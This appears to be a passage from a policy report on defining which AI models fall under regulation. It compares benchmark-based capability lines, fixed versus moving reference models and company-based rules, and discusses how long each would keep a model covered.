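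Removing any one of the four tests changed the ranking of the models only slightly. A badly run test affected it much more. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It got 50% on MMLU-Pro, so the tiered procedure would have eliminated it immediately. According to the study, its data are a proof of concept, and a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

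Developers might also get low scores on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, and they propose that a regulator's result should override the developer's if the regulator gets substantially better performance by the same method. They also suggest hidden test questions. Even with these measures, the basket would test general ability rather than particular dangers, since none of its questions are chosen to show whether a model can help with weapons.

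### Fixed and moving reference models

How such a line drifts depends almost entirely on which reference model is chosen. If the law names GPT-4o permanently, the line behaves like any other fixed capability line, and followers soon cross it and stay above it. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B was already among the nine models that reached GPT-4o's score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a moving reference instead. Every six months, the regulator would replace tests that had become too easy and reset the line just below the weakest model still among the most advanced. Their example of such a model was GPT-4o in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Neither is in their data, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would count as having high-impact capabilities.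 The other seven that had qualified, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, would no longer do so, although none had become less capable.

A simple rule shows how long a frontier-relative line covers a model. Suppose the reference is always the best model of R months earlier, and a developer matches the leaders L months after they reach some level. The law then covers the developer's model for

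R − L months

from its release, and never covers it if L is greater than R. With R at 12 months, a new leading model stays under the law for a year, and an open-weight model that arrives six months later stays for six months. With R at five months, the open-weight model is never covered. Under a fixed reference, both models would stay covered indefinitely.

When a legislature cares about the frontier, a fixed line covers more and more models that the legislature did not mean to cover. A frontier-relative line prevents this by keeping the number of covered models roughly stable, as a compute line tied to the largest training run does. But the regulator has to keep finding harder tests, because easy tests on which every new model gets nearly full marks cannot separate this year's leaders from last year's, though they are enough to show that a model is better than GPT-4o.

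But the line also stops covering systems that are still as dangerous as they were. With R at 12 months, the law would stop covering Albatross in late 2027, when it could do as much harm as before and might have many more users. This is safe only if society has adapted to Albatross's abilities by then, and the rule includes no check for this. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because people can keep using their copies long after the developer's duties have ended.

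In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to the AI Act's definition on similar grounds. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models. A much weaker model can cause widespread disruption if banks, employers and public authorities all depend on it. Their concern is wider than weapons or loss of control, but the same reasoning applies to any harm an older model can still cause.

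Some duties can reasonably end when a model falls behind the frontier. Requiring a developer to search for unknown dangers makes the most sense for new leading models, because researchers have had time to study older ones. But securing a model that can help with a biological weapon remains useful for as long as it can do so. A law could therefore use a frontier-relative line for exploratory tests and a fixed line for safeguards against known dangers.

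Proposals for a moving definition do not always separate these aims. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop and regularly update a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks. It also wants the category to remain relatively small. The definition can meet both goals only while few models have the dangerous capabilities. Once hundreds have them, the federal body will have to either let the category grow or exclude some of those models.

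### Regulating companies instead of models

All these designs still depend on measuring individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses.

Such a law would avoid several problems with compute lines. It would still apply if a large company trained its best model with fewer operations than last year's, or distilled it from another model, because the company would be just as large. It would also cover a model that the company uses internally before anyone outside has tested it. Some safety measures, such as protecting models from theft or giving staff a way to report problems, already concern the whole company.

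Caputo (2025) notes that compute lines let regulators focus on the firms best able to bear the burden of regulation, but sees growing evidence that developers are moving away from ever larger initial training runs. If that continues, naming large companies directly would keep the focus on those firms as compute lines become less able to do so.

But a company's size is an even less direct measure of danger than training compute. Under a company-based law, a start-up that trains a model as capable as Albatross would have no duties, and such start-ups become more likely as methods improve and computation gets cheaper. A large company whose only model is Ostrich would have the full set of duties. Such a law therefore suits a legislature that wants to cover the frontier, as long as only rich companies can reach it, but it works much less well for one concerned with a fixed level of danger.

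Legislators would also need a threshold for which companies count as large. AI development spending would be a better measure than revenue, because a retailer may have high revenue and train no advanced models. But a fixed spending threshold can drift too. It would gradually stop covering companies that reach the same capability for less money, and start covering others as budgets grow.

The American state laws already combine a revenue floor with a compute line, but a developer escapes the heaviest duties by staying below either one. A legislature worried about danger could instead cover every large AI developer, plus any smaller one whose model crosses a capability line. Kestrel would then come under the law automatically if a company like Google had trained it, but if a start-up had, someone would still have to test the model first.
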